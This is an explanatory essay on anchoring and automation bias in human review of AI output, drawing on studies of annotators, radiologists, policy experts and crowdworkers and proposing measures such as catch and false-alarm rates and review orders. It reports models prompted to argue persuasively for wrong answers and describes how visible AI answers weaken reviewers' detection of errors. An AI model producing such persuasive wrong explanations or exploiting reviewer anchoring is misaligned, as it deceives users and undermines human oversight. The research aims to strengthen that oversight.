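# Anchoring effects in human review of AI-generated text

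## What anchoring is and how to measure a reviewer's work

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a value or answer they have already seen. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly using numerical estimates such as prices, distances and prison terms. It matters in the review of AI-generated text because reviewers usually see the AI's answer before forming their own. For example, an engineer might read an explanation of a failure before deciding whether it is correct, or a clerk might read a summary before the file itself. The AI's answer can influence their judgement and lead them to approve its mistakes.

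The running example is an invented case. A company exports its sales data every night, and one night the export crashes. An AI system goes through the records and writes a failure report that gives the symptom (the export crashed), a cause (the file was too large) and a fix (double the memory). The symptom is right, but an engineer who reads the log closely finds that a recent software change started a retry loop, in which the program repeats a failed step endlessly and uses up memory. So the stated cause is wrong, and doubling the memory only delays the next crash. The reviewer has to notice this after already reading that the file was too large.

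### The experiments of 1974

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in the form most later research has used. People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. The adjustment is typically too small, so different starting values lead to different estimates, each biased toward its starting value.

In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then moved up or down from the number to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accurate answers did not reduce the difference.

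In another experiment, high school students received no anchor. They had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is enough time for a few multiplications and a guess at the rest, and the first few steps give a much larger result when the sequence starts from 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one; the correct answer is 40,320. A person's own unfinished work can evidently act as an anchor too, so hiding a machine's answer from a reviewer does not remove every anchor from the task.

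Professional experience does not prevent anchoring. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe a study of trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. In the same case, some judges considered a prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison and others a demand for 12 months. The judges with the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, even though the demand came openly from a computer science student in the prosecutor's role. Inexperienced law students shifted to a similar degree. This study is much closer to a review than the wheel of fortune experiment is, because a professional has the evidence, reads somebody else's proposed answer, and then decides.

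The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* gathered 2,601 effect sizes and found a large average effect, with a Hedges' g of 0.825 (the gap between two groups in standard deviations). The effect stayed large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, but individual results varied greatly. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people had only come across it in an earlier task, or when they had incentives for accuracy or help resisting the bias. Some of these findings are hard to reconcile with the wheel of fortune experiment and with the finding that payment made no difference.

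The weak effect of random anchors is little reassurance for the review of AI output, because a machine's answer addresses the question the reviewer has to decide and is often correct, so the reviewer has reason to pay attention to it. The results on incentives and on help against the bias are more encouraging. All of these effects, however, concern numbers. A written explanation such as "The file was too large" is not a point on a scale that a reviewer can adjust up or down, and experiments with written material are needed to find out whether it has a comparable effect.

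### Two explanations of the pull

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as adjustment that stops too early. Later researchers described this adjustment as a loop in which a person tests whether the current value is plausible, moves away from it if it is not, and stops at the first value that passes. Suppose a participant finds any figure between 25 and 45 per cent plausible. The participant will stop at the end of that range nearest the starting value, which is 45 when starting from 65 and 25 when starting from 10.

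Mussweiler and colleagues argue that this account does not explain why plausible anchors also shift estimates, since a person has no reason to adjust away from a plausible value. They prefer to explain anchoring by selective memory search. Someone asked whether the African share is above or below 65 per cent first considers whether it could be 65 per cent, and recalls facts that would fit, such as that Africa is a huge continent and has more countries than one can keep in mind. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate, and they push it upwards. *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* presented this view in 1997, based on three studies.

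In one experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were words. Those given the high price were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those given the low price were quicker with words associated with cheap cars. The comparison had apparently made one part of their knowledge about cars easier to recall. Similarly, a question about the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifts later estimates of its height more than estimates of its width, whereas a bare number left over in memory should affect both equally.

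Later tests have cast doubt on both explanations. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, some under a two-minute limit. The anchors had a strong effect, with estimates about 1,570 kilometres higher for high anchors than for low ones, but the time limit did not significantly strengthen it. The test was imperfect because people under the limit reported feeling hardly more hurried than the others, even though they spent less than half as long on the task. Röseler and colleagues also regard the selective-search account as falsified by earlier work, but "falsified" is a strong word for that evidence, which consists largely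 of failures to find an effect the account predicts.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue for both mechanisms in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*. They tracked the eyes of 97 participants who estimated, among other things, the prices of products shown with customer reviews. Participants who had an anchor spent about 17 per cent less time looking at the relevant information than those who had none. Their gaze was also quicker and more mobile, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a search guided by the anchor. Participants who already had a number may also have simply seen less work left to do. Either interpretation is worrying for anyone who designs a review, because participants spent less time on the material that could have corrected the anchor. In a second experiment, 31 participants moved further from anchors that were further from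 the truth, but still not far enough, which fits the adjustment account.

Because the explanation is still unsettled, it would be unwise to build a review procedure on either mechanism alone. Selective search seems the more natural explanation for prose, since no series of intermediate causes leads from "file too large" to "retry loop". An engineer could easily open the log with file size in mind, look for signs of memory trouble, find plenty, and close the log. Every line the engineer read would be accurate, but they would have missed the line about the software change further up.

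### Automation bias, confirmation bias and acquiescence

Other habits of mind can lead a reviewer to pass the same faulty report, and they call for different remedies.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. In the export case, an example is the engineer who never opens the log because the system is usually right. Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks conscientiously, and it doesn't require trust in the source, since people can be anchored by a number from a wheel of fortune. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts automation bias with its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust automated decisions and prefer human ones. The same reviewer may lean either way, depending on how hard the task is and how much the reviewer knows about AI.

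Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to disregard the rest. An engineer who has complained for a year that the export server has too little memory will readily accept the file-size explanation from any source, and would have reached it without an AI system. If the selective-search account is right, anchoring is much like confirmation bias, except that the hypothesis comes from outside rather than from the reviewer. A practical way to tell the two apart is a blind judgement, made before or without seeing the AI's answer. If engineers who judge blind also blame the file size, the AI's answer did not cause the error.

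Acquiescence is the habit of saying yes to a question largely regardless of its content. It comes from the question, politeness and fatigue more than from the text under review. An agreement prompt, meaning a general question such as "Do you agree with this report?", makes acquiescence easy. Reversing the question exposes the habit. Someone who answers yes to "Is the stated cause correct?" and would also have answered yes to "Is the stated cause mistaken?" has not judged the cause.

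Survey researchers met a version of this mixture long before language models. In what they call dependent verification, one person assigns a code to a written survey answer and a second person, who can see that code, checks it. Beck and colleagues apply the theory of dependent verification to pre-annotation, in which a machine proposes each label and a person accepts or corrects it. According to the theory, people save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, and let their liking for a source or their confidence in it replace reasoning. They also expect a suggestion to follow some logic, so they look for sense in an answer that may have none. That last tendency seems especially relevant to fluent prose, where even a wrong explanation comes with reasons, although the theory grew out of coding short answers, not reviewing reports.

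An engineer ticks the same box whether they skipped the log or read it with file size already in mind, so we can't tell from an accepted error which of these habits produced it.

### When following the machine is reasonable

A reviewer who gives way to a machine has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers. The machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the reviewer, judging blind, 70 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the machine is no more likely to slip on the cases where the reviewer slips. Then in 27 cases out of 100 the machine is right and the reviewer wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27), and in 7 cases the reviewer is right and the machine wrong (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). They disagree in 34 cases altogether, and the machine is right in 27 of them:

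0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

A reviewer who knows nothing about a case except that their answer differs from the machine's should therefore switch to the machine's answer, which will be right about 79 per cent of the time. More generally, if the machine is right with probability *p* and the reviewer with probability *q*, the machine's chance of being right when they disagree is *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)], which exceeds one half exactly when *p* is greater than *q*. For this reason, Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling such deference a bias.

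The 70 per cent figure is an average over all cases, and reviewers usually know more about the case before them than that average implies. An engineer who has found the retry loop in the log is far more reliable on this failure than on failures in general. If engineers with evidence of that quality are right 95 per cent of the time, the same formula gives the machine only a 32 per cent chance of being right when the two disagree, so the engineer should stand firm. Whether to defer depends on how good the reviewer's evidence is on the particular point, compared with the machine's record on similar points.

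The calculation is even harder for written reports, because a failure can have dozens of possible causes, so the machine and the reviewer can disagree and both be wrong. It also assumes that their errors are independent, which can easily stop being true. With two possible answers and independent errors, the machine and the reviewer agree in 66 cases out of 100 and are right in 63 of those, so agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct. When the reviewer reads the machine's answer first, the reviewer's errors begin to follow the machine's, and agreement becomes weaker evidence.

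A reviewer who always defers to the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the machine alone, and one who never defers is right 70 per cent of the time. Review can improve on the machine only in the 7 cases in 100 where the reviewer is right and the machine is wrong. To tell these from the 27 where the machine is right and the reviewer is wrong, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the machine's text. Anchoring does harm when it keeps the reviewer from looking for that evidence or giving it proper weight.

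### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and agreement rate

Reviewers can be right or wrong to accept an output, so the number of acceptances is a poor measure of a review's quality. Describing that quality requires three rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong machine outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct machine outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. The agreement rate is the share of all machine outputs that the reviewer accepts.

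In another invented example, a reviewer checks 100 AI-written failure reports, 10 of which are wrong. The reviewer catches 4 of the 10 and also flags 9 of the 90 correct ones.

| | Reviewer marks as wrong | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Correct reports | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All reports | 13 | 87 | 100 |

The catch rate is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10 per cent. The agreement rate is 87 per cent. Because 90 per cent of the reports were correct, a manager who sees only the agreement rate could reasonably conclude that the reviewer is well calibrated, or even a little strict, although the reviewer missed 6 of the 10 errors.

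Very different reviewers can have the same 87 per cent agreement rate. A reviewer who catches all 10 errors and wrongly flags 3 correct reports accepts 87, as does one who catches no errors and wrongly flags 13. The agreement rate also changes little when a reviewer improves. If the reviewer in the table learned to catch 9 errors instead of 4, with no change in false alarms, agreement would fall from 87 to 82 per cent, and the manager might think the reviewer had got worse.

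The share of correct verdicts is not much better as a measure. The reviewer in the table reaches the right verdict on 85 reports, the 4 caught errors and the 81 rightly accepted. Somebody who approved all 100 unread would be right on 90. When errors are rare, any measure that pools all reports gives a high score to a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

The catch rate is also not enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect one. The reviewer in the table flags 13 reports, 9 of which are sound, and whoever has to follow up those flags will soon stop taking them seriously. Beck and colleagues call overlooking mistakes undercorrection and changing correct suggestions overcorrection. They also warn about relying on agreement between reviewers. Studies of pre-annotation often use it as a measure of quality, but it can make the work look better than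 it is when the same machine suggestion has influenced everyone, as when two engineers both accept the file-size story.

To fill in the rows of the table, you have to know which reports are wrong, and in daily work nobody does. Ordinary review records give only an agreement rate. One way around this is to use a planted error, a known mistake put into the material to measure whether reviewers catch it. With prose, you also have to decide carefully what counts as a catch. Suppose an engineer marks the export report as wrong because it gives the time of the crash in the wrong format. That counts as a success in the table, but the company still doubles the memory. The catch should count only if the engineer rejects the stated cause. The records can show this only if somebody asked a specific question, one about a single checkable part of the text, such as "Does the log support file size as the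 cause of the crash?"

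## How much a visible machine answer changes the verdict

The most direct way to measure how much a machine's answer influences reviewers is to give the same material to people who can see the answer and people who can't. Researchers who build language datasets did this years before chatbots, because they worried that this influence would distort their evaluations. They often had a program label a text first and asked people to correct the labels, then used the corrected labels to score programs of the same kind. If the people leaned towards the program's labels when correcting them, its score would be too high.

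### Correcting a parser's output

Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested this on grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). Five MIT students with months of practice at the task annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They gave each word a part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb, then linked it to the word it depends on and named the type of link. A parser is a program that makes these links automatically.

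For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the students to different jobs. One annotated it from scratch, and a second reviewed that work. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the draft. Every sentence therefore had three reviewed versions that differed only in where the draft came from. Including a reviewed human draft let the researchers separate the effect of the draft from the effect of the review itself.

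The researchers then scored both parsers against each version. The table gives the percentage of words for which a parser got both the link and its type right.

| Version used as the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human draft | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Reviewed Turbo draft | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Reviewed RBG draft | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers scored about the same on the human-based key, but each beat the other on the key made from its own output. Turbo's measured errors fell from about 18 to 11 per 100 words on its own key, although the parser had not changed. Each parser also scored two to three points higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human-based key. Berzak and colleagues attribute this second gain to choices that both parsers make and human annotators don't.

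Reviewers may have accepted a parser's choice because it was better, so a higher score does not prove that they made mistakes. The fifth student ranked the versions wherever they disagreed, without knowing their sources. On disagreements about links, these judges preferred the human-based version to the Turbo-based one 64 per cent of the time and to the RBG-based one 61 per cent of the time. The preference was about 78 per cent where a reviewer had approved a link that only one parser proposed, and 58 per cent where both parsers had proposed the same link. For tags and link types, the judges were almost evenly split. Most of the harm to quality therefore came from errors that only one parser made, and some of the inflation in scores probably came from questions with two defensible answers.

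On the review form, reviewers had to delete a mark beside each word to approve its existing label. The researchers added the marks to prevent passive approval, but the bias still appeared. Correcting a label still took more typing than approving it, so the extra effort may account for part of the effect.

*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) reports more favourable results for pre-annotation. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected the same sentences after a program had tagged them. With the best program, which was 96.4 per cent accurate, the weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1 to 97.1 per cent. The stronger annotator's accuracy barely changed with that program (98.4 to 98.2 per cent) but fell from 98.1 to 95.8 per cent with one that was only 81.6 per cent accurate. Fort and Sagot attributed the drop to lapses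 in concentration, because the errors were so obvious. Ten sentences took the two annotators about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes by hand, and about 2.5 minutes each with the best program's tags.

The type of error also changed. The stronger annotator made scattered mistakes when working by hand, but more systematic ones when shown the best program's tags. Typically, the annotator tagged a past participle as an adjective, as the program regularly did. Both annotators made that mistake four times in the same 25 sentences, yet their agreement on those sentences was 0.983, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.947 for the work done by hand. Beck and colleagues' warning about relying on agreement between reviewers applies here. The study had only two annotators, and they always did the manual version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

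### Suggestions from language models

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 and four policy experts, using transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first listed the topics discussed. Two worked from the transcripts alone, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged these into a list of 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and ended up with 12. They mostly grouped or deleted its suggestions and added few topics of their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which, including policing and surveillance, did not appear in any form on GPT-4's list.

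Omissions like this are a particular danger with prose. A reviewer can compare each sentence of the failure report with the log and never ask about the software change, because the report doesn't mention it.

In the second stage, each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions visible and one without. Experts chose 44 per cent of the topics GPT-4 had assigned when they could not see its suggestions, and 71 per cent when they could. They worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. The share of GPT-4's topics they chose rose from 31 to 85 per cent on one transcript but only from 68 to 71 per cent on another, so an average based on four experts is only a rough guide. There was no independent answer key, and some of the added topics may have been correct ones that an expert working alone had missed.

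*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks, in which several answers can be reasonable. The workers followed a language model's suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate language models, measured performance rose significantly, just as it had for the parsers. Unlike the policy experts, these workers were no faster with suggestions, but they were more confident in their answers.

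In all these studies the machine proposed an answer, but some review tools use a machine to look for faults, and people can follow it there too. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI models flagged faults in AI-generated video advertisements for products, and reviewers saw the flags. The reviewers accepted 75 per cent of the flags about how the product looked, although only 46 per cent of them matched labels that people had made blind. Two reviewers went through 60 of the advertisements with the flags hidden. Even when they took at least 4.1 minutes over a review, they marked product faults in only 35 per cent of scenes, compared with 65 per cent for the majority of reviewers who saw the flags.

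The flags may have drawn attention to real faults that the two blind reviewers missed, and one of those reviewers was new to the advertisements. The comparison is descriptive and concerns video, but it suggests that a fault-finding tool could raise a reviewer's false-alarm rate along with the catch rate.

### Wrong answers with reasons attached

Unlike a label, a failure report gives reasons for its conclusion. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) chose a plausible second-best answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They then told language models to convince the audience that this wrong answer was correct. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, the correct option was "control", but the model argued for "trouble" by describing the conflicts and challenges that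 governments face.

Online workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5 each time. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for explanations by GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude, and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large enough to matter much in practice. The gap between the highest and lowest starting averages was larger than any of these increases, which suggests that the scale is imprecise. There was no control group, so some of the increase may come from asking the same question again after showing people an argument.

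The workers also rated the factual correctness of the GPT-4 explanations at 4.68 out of 5 on average. An argument for a wrong answer can apparently consist mostly of statements that readers accept as true. A reviewer who checks each sentence of a failure report for accuracy may find nothing wrong, even when the sentences don't support the conclusion.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, provide much stronger causal evidence. In five experiments, they randomly assigned 3,132 people to answer six questions about films with or without AI advice. They chose questions about small visual details that online text rarely mentions, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, so that the AI system would almost always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

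In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask for it declined 6 per cent. The fourth study most resembles a review because the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. When nothing was at stake, participants without advice declined 35 per cent of the questions and got 27 per cent right, while those who saw the advice declined 1 per cent and got 7 per cent right. Some participants must therefore have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. Confidence rose while accuracy fell. In the study that measured confidence, participants without advice rated theirs at 30 out of 100 and those with access to advice at 76, again with nothing at stake.

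Financial stakes helped a little. Some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth study, these stakes raised the share of correct answers among people who saw the advice from 7 to 14 per cent, about half the 27 per cent among people without advice. In the studies where advice was optional, participants also asked for it less often when money was at stake.

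Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this behaviour cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who had found AI systems useful for other questions could reasonably have expected a good answer, so the experiments show the harm from following bad advice more clearly than they show irrationality. It is also unknown whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the advice were usually right. Participants had no source document to check, whereas an engineer has the log. Even so, "I can't tell from this log" is sometimes the correct verdict on a failure report, and the experiments give reason to fear that a fluent explanation on the screen would make reviewers less willing to give that verdict.

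### How gains and losses cancel in an average

Illingworth (2026) reported in a newsletter article, *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, that people working alone caught 36.7 per cent of an AI system's mistakes and people with AI help caught 20.6 per cent, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures come from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Illingworth credits the work to researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. One author comes from each, but Sampura Research led the project.

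The raters worked on 3,957 questions with known answers. Some were about whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, and others were about whether a household robot should refuse a task. Unassisted raters answered without seeing a machine's verdict. In one form of assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer, so all the percentages describe groups of three rather than individual raters.

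The newsletter's comparison covers questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone in a separate test. The advice on the raters' screens was not necessarily wrong on those questions. It could include the correct answer among its candidates, and on two sets of questions the standalone model could search the web while the assistant could not. Committees answered 36.7 per cent of these questions correctly without assistance and 20.6 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions. Neither figure is a catch rate, which would measure how often people rejected a wrong answer that they had in front of them.

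Overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent without help and 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 per cent of the questions.

| Correct human answers | On the 653 questions Sonnet got right | On the 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistance | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The assisted committees gained 48 correct answers on the questions Sonnet got right. They lost 56 on the questions it got wrong, nearly half of their correct answers there, but their total fell by only 8.

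The change in average accuracy is a weighted sum. If the machine is right on a share *p* of the questions, then

change in average = *p* × (change where the machine is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change where it is wrong)

For Sonnet this gives 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 percentage points. With Gemini's form of help, average accuracy rose by 2 points, but the average hides a fall from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on the questions Gemini got wrong.

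As the machine improves, the harm it does when it is wrong becomes harder to see in the average. If the machine were right 90 per cent of the time and the changes in each group stayed the same as for Sonnet, average accuracy would rise by about 5 points (0.9 × 7.3 − 0.1 × 16.1), but people would still lose nearly half of their correct answers where the machine failed. That may be a good result if the human answer is the final product, but it is a bad one if the person is there to check the machine. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the committee would be right on 78.0 per cent of the questions if the committee were unassisted, but on only about 72 per cent if it were assisted.

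Offering alternatives did little to prevent the losses. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was correct, raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11 per cent of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons may have persuaded them. In one example, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and disclosed the tip's role in a message to its manager. All three unassisted raters correctly judged the message not deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included a case for each side, and all three assisted raters called the message deceptive, although they reported less confidence than the unassisted raters. Shi and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a loss, so it does not show how common such cases are.

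We can't conclude from this study that the assistance caused these differences. The researchers recruited participants for the conditions in separate rounds, and their records don't show random assignment, so some of the gap may reflect who took part in each round. The randomized experiments on parsing and film questions make it more plausible that the visible answer had an effect, but we can't use them to estimate how large it was here.

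### When people give the machine too little weight

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with 1,592 members of the public on an identification task. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation, and could then change their minds. Members of the public switched to incorrect advice in only 9 per cent of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

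These results suggest that people don't simply follow whatever a machine tells them. They also agree with older research on advice, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. Marcoccia and colleagues cite that research as evidence against their own findings. When reviewers give a machine too little weight, they raise false alarms.

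The 9 per cent does not translate directly into a catch rate because it is a share of trials, not of wrong recommendations. The comparison between the two kinds of mistake also depends on how often the advice was right, since more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it. The experiment could detect only one form of automation bias, which is following a wrong recommendation. It could not show whether people overlook a problem that the machine never mentions.

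Hiding the machine's answer also has drawbacks. The weaker annotator in Fort and Sagot's experiment would have been three points less accurate without the best program's tags. In the study by Shi and colleagues, both forms of assistance were associated with an improvement of more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness.

The participants who resisted bad advice in the identification task had already committed to an answer when they saw the recommendation, whereas those in the film experiments could read the machine's answer before giving their own. This difference in order may partly explain why one group followed the advice more readily than the other, but the tasks, the participants and the quality of the advice also differed. Only an experiment that varies the order alone can show how much it matters.

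## Deciding when the reviewer sees the machine's text

Somebody has to decide the order in which an engineer checking the export report sees the report, reads the log and forms their own opinion. That order affects which mistakes get through, how long the review takes and what record it leaves.

### Four orders for the export report

| Order | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
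| Report first | Read the full report | Check the log | Give a verdict |
| Evidence first | Read the log | Read the full report | Give a verdict |
| Own judgement first | Read the log and write down a cause | Read the full report | Keep or change the judgement |
| Conclusion held back | Read the report without its cause and fix, plus the log lines it quotes | Write down a cause | See the AI's cause and fix, then give a verdict |

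Engineers see the report first by default if the company doesn't consider the order. This arrangement takes the fewest resources. It also protects against wasted searching and the engineer's own oversights, because the report gives the time of the crash and the part of a long log to open. But it doesn't protect against anchoring. It is failing if engineers accept wrong causes that colleagues who haven't seen the report reject.

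When the evidence comes first, the engineer has a fair chance of noticing the software change before anyone suggests another explanation. Reading takes longer, though, because nobody has narrowed the search. There is also no requirement to reach a conclusion before seeing the report, so an engineer who knows the answer is on the next screen can scroll through the log and wait for it. That engineer then accepts the same wrong causes as when the report comes first, and the only sign may be that the log was open for just a few seconds.

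Asking for a written blind judgement closes that loophole. The engineer might write "retry loop after the software change" and only then open the report. The company then knows what the engineer thought beforehand, and can count how often engineers switch and in which direction. However, engineers must fully diagnose every failure, including those the AI system got right. They may also hardly ever change their minds, even when the report is right, which raises the false-alarm rate. Or they may write "memory problem" or "unclear" just to unlock the next screen.

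Withholding the AI system's conclusion is a compromise. The engineer sees the symptom, the time of the crash and the log lines the system selected, but not the stated cause, which is most likely to act as an anchor. This saves much of the searching, but the selected lines can still reveal the conclusion. For example, a system that attributes the crash to file size will probably quote lines about file size and memory. If engineers who see only the quoted lines name the AI's cause much more often than engineers who have the whole log, the selection is still anchoring them. The company also needs reports with separate fields, since it is hard to hide a cause that the text mentions in every paragraph.

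### Radiologists who answer before or after the AI

Two experiments that compare such orders tested visual decisions, using X-rays and photographs of meals. Applying their findings about timing to the review of prose is an extrapolation.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw this information together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and could then revise it. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience but do not report random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the results.

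| Percentage | AI visible from the start | AI visible after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91 | 89 |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71 | 65 |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96 | 94 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62 | 66 |
| Images for which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36 | 17 |

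The overall agreement rates are high and close together because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and everybody agrees about those. The influence of the display is easier to see around the 60 per cent line. A finding the AI system scores at 59 per cent is almost as likely, by its estimate, as one at 60, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the line and 48 per cent of those just above it. In the other group the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. That group hardly ever revised a diagnosis after seeing the triangles, so most of its 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The first group's jump was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better measure of the triangle's effect.

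The two rows on clearer findings cover cases where the researchers expected radiologists to agree, so the answer key is most reliable there. Because each finding is either present or absent, a radiologist who is correct when the AI is wrong has caught its error. Radiologists caught 62 per cent of the AI's errors when its output was visible from the start and 66 per cent when it was delayed, with false-alarm rates of 4 and 6 per cent respectively. The difference in catch rates is no larger than its margin of error. If it is real, the delay adds four correct answers per hundred where the AI is wrong and loses two per hundred where it is right. Showing the output from the start would then give better average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. A company that wants the most correct diagnoses could reasonably choose a different order from one that wants to catch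 the most errors.

In an unplanned analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that showing the AI output early mattered mostly for non-critical findings. Radiologists reported 76 per cent of the flagged non-critical findings when the output was visible from the start and 65 per cent when it appeared later. For findings that needed immediate care, the shares were 67 and 65 per cent, possibly because the radiologists worked harder on them.

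The provisional diagnosis did not lengthen the work, which averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, perhaps partly because radiologists who had already answered often spent very little time on the AI's output. Individual speeds also varied so much, from about one minute per image to more than six, that a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference. The radiologists who answered first still felt slowed down. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

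The delay may also have made radiologists less likely to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for those who saw it only after making their own diagnosis. For critical findings the shares were 22 and 9 per cent, though some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Disagreement with the AI is a good reason to look again, and people who have already finished a diagnosis seem less inclined to do so.

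### Making people wait or answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran a larger experiment with random assignment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the photographs and suggested replacements, giving figures for flavour and carbohydrates as reasons.

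Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. Three other designs used obstacles that make people think before they accept an answer, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In one, participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. This design is close to the evidence-first order. In the third, they had to click to see the suggestion. Each participant worked with two of the designs, and some worked without any AI.

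When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, 64 per cent of answers followed it if the suggestion appeared at once, compared with 48 per cent in the forcing designs, which made people think first. The forcing designs raised the share of correct choices from 8 to 27 per cent, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. People without any AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong suggestions.

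Across all questions, people answered 57 per cent correctly with the forcing designs and 56 per cent with the others. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the average by nearly 5 points. It rose by 1, so people using the forcing designs must have lost about 5 points where the AI was right. Forcing people to think first made them rely less on the AI in general, but gave them only a limited ability to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

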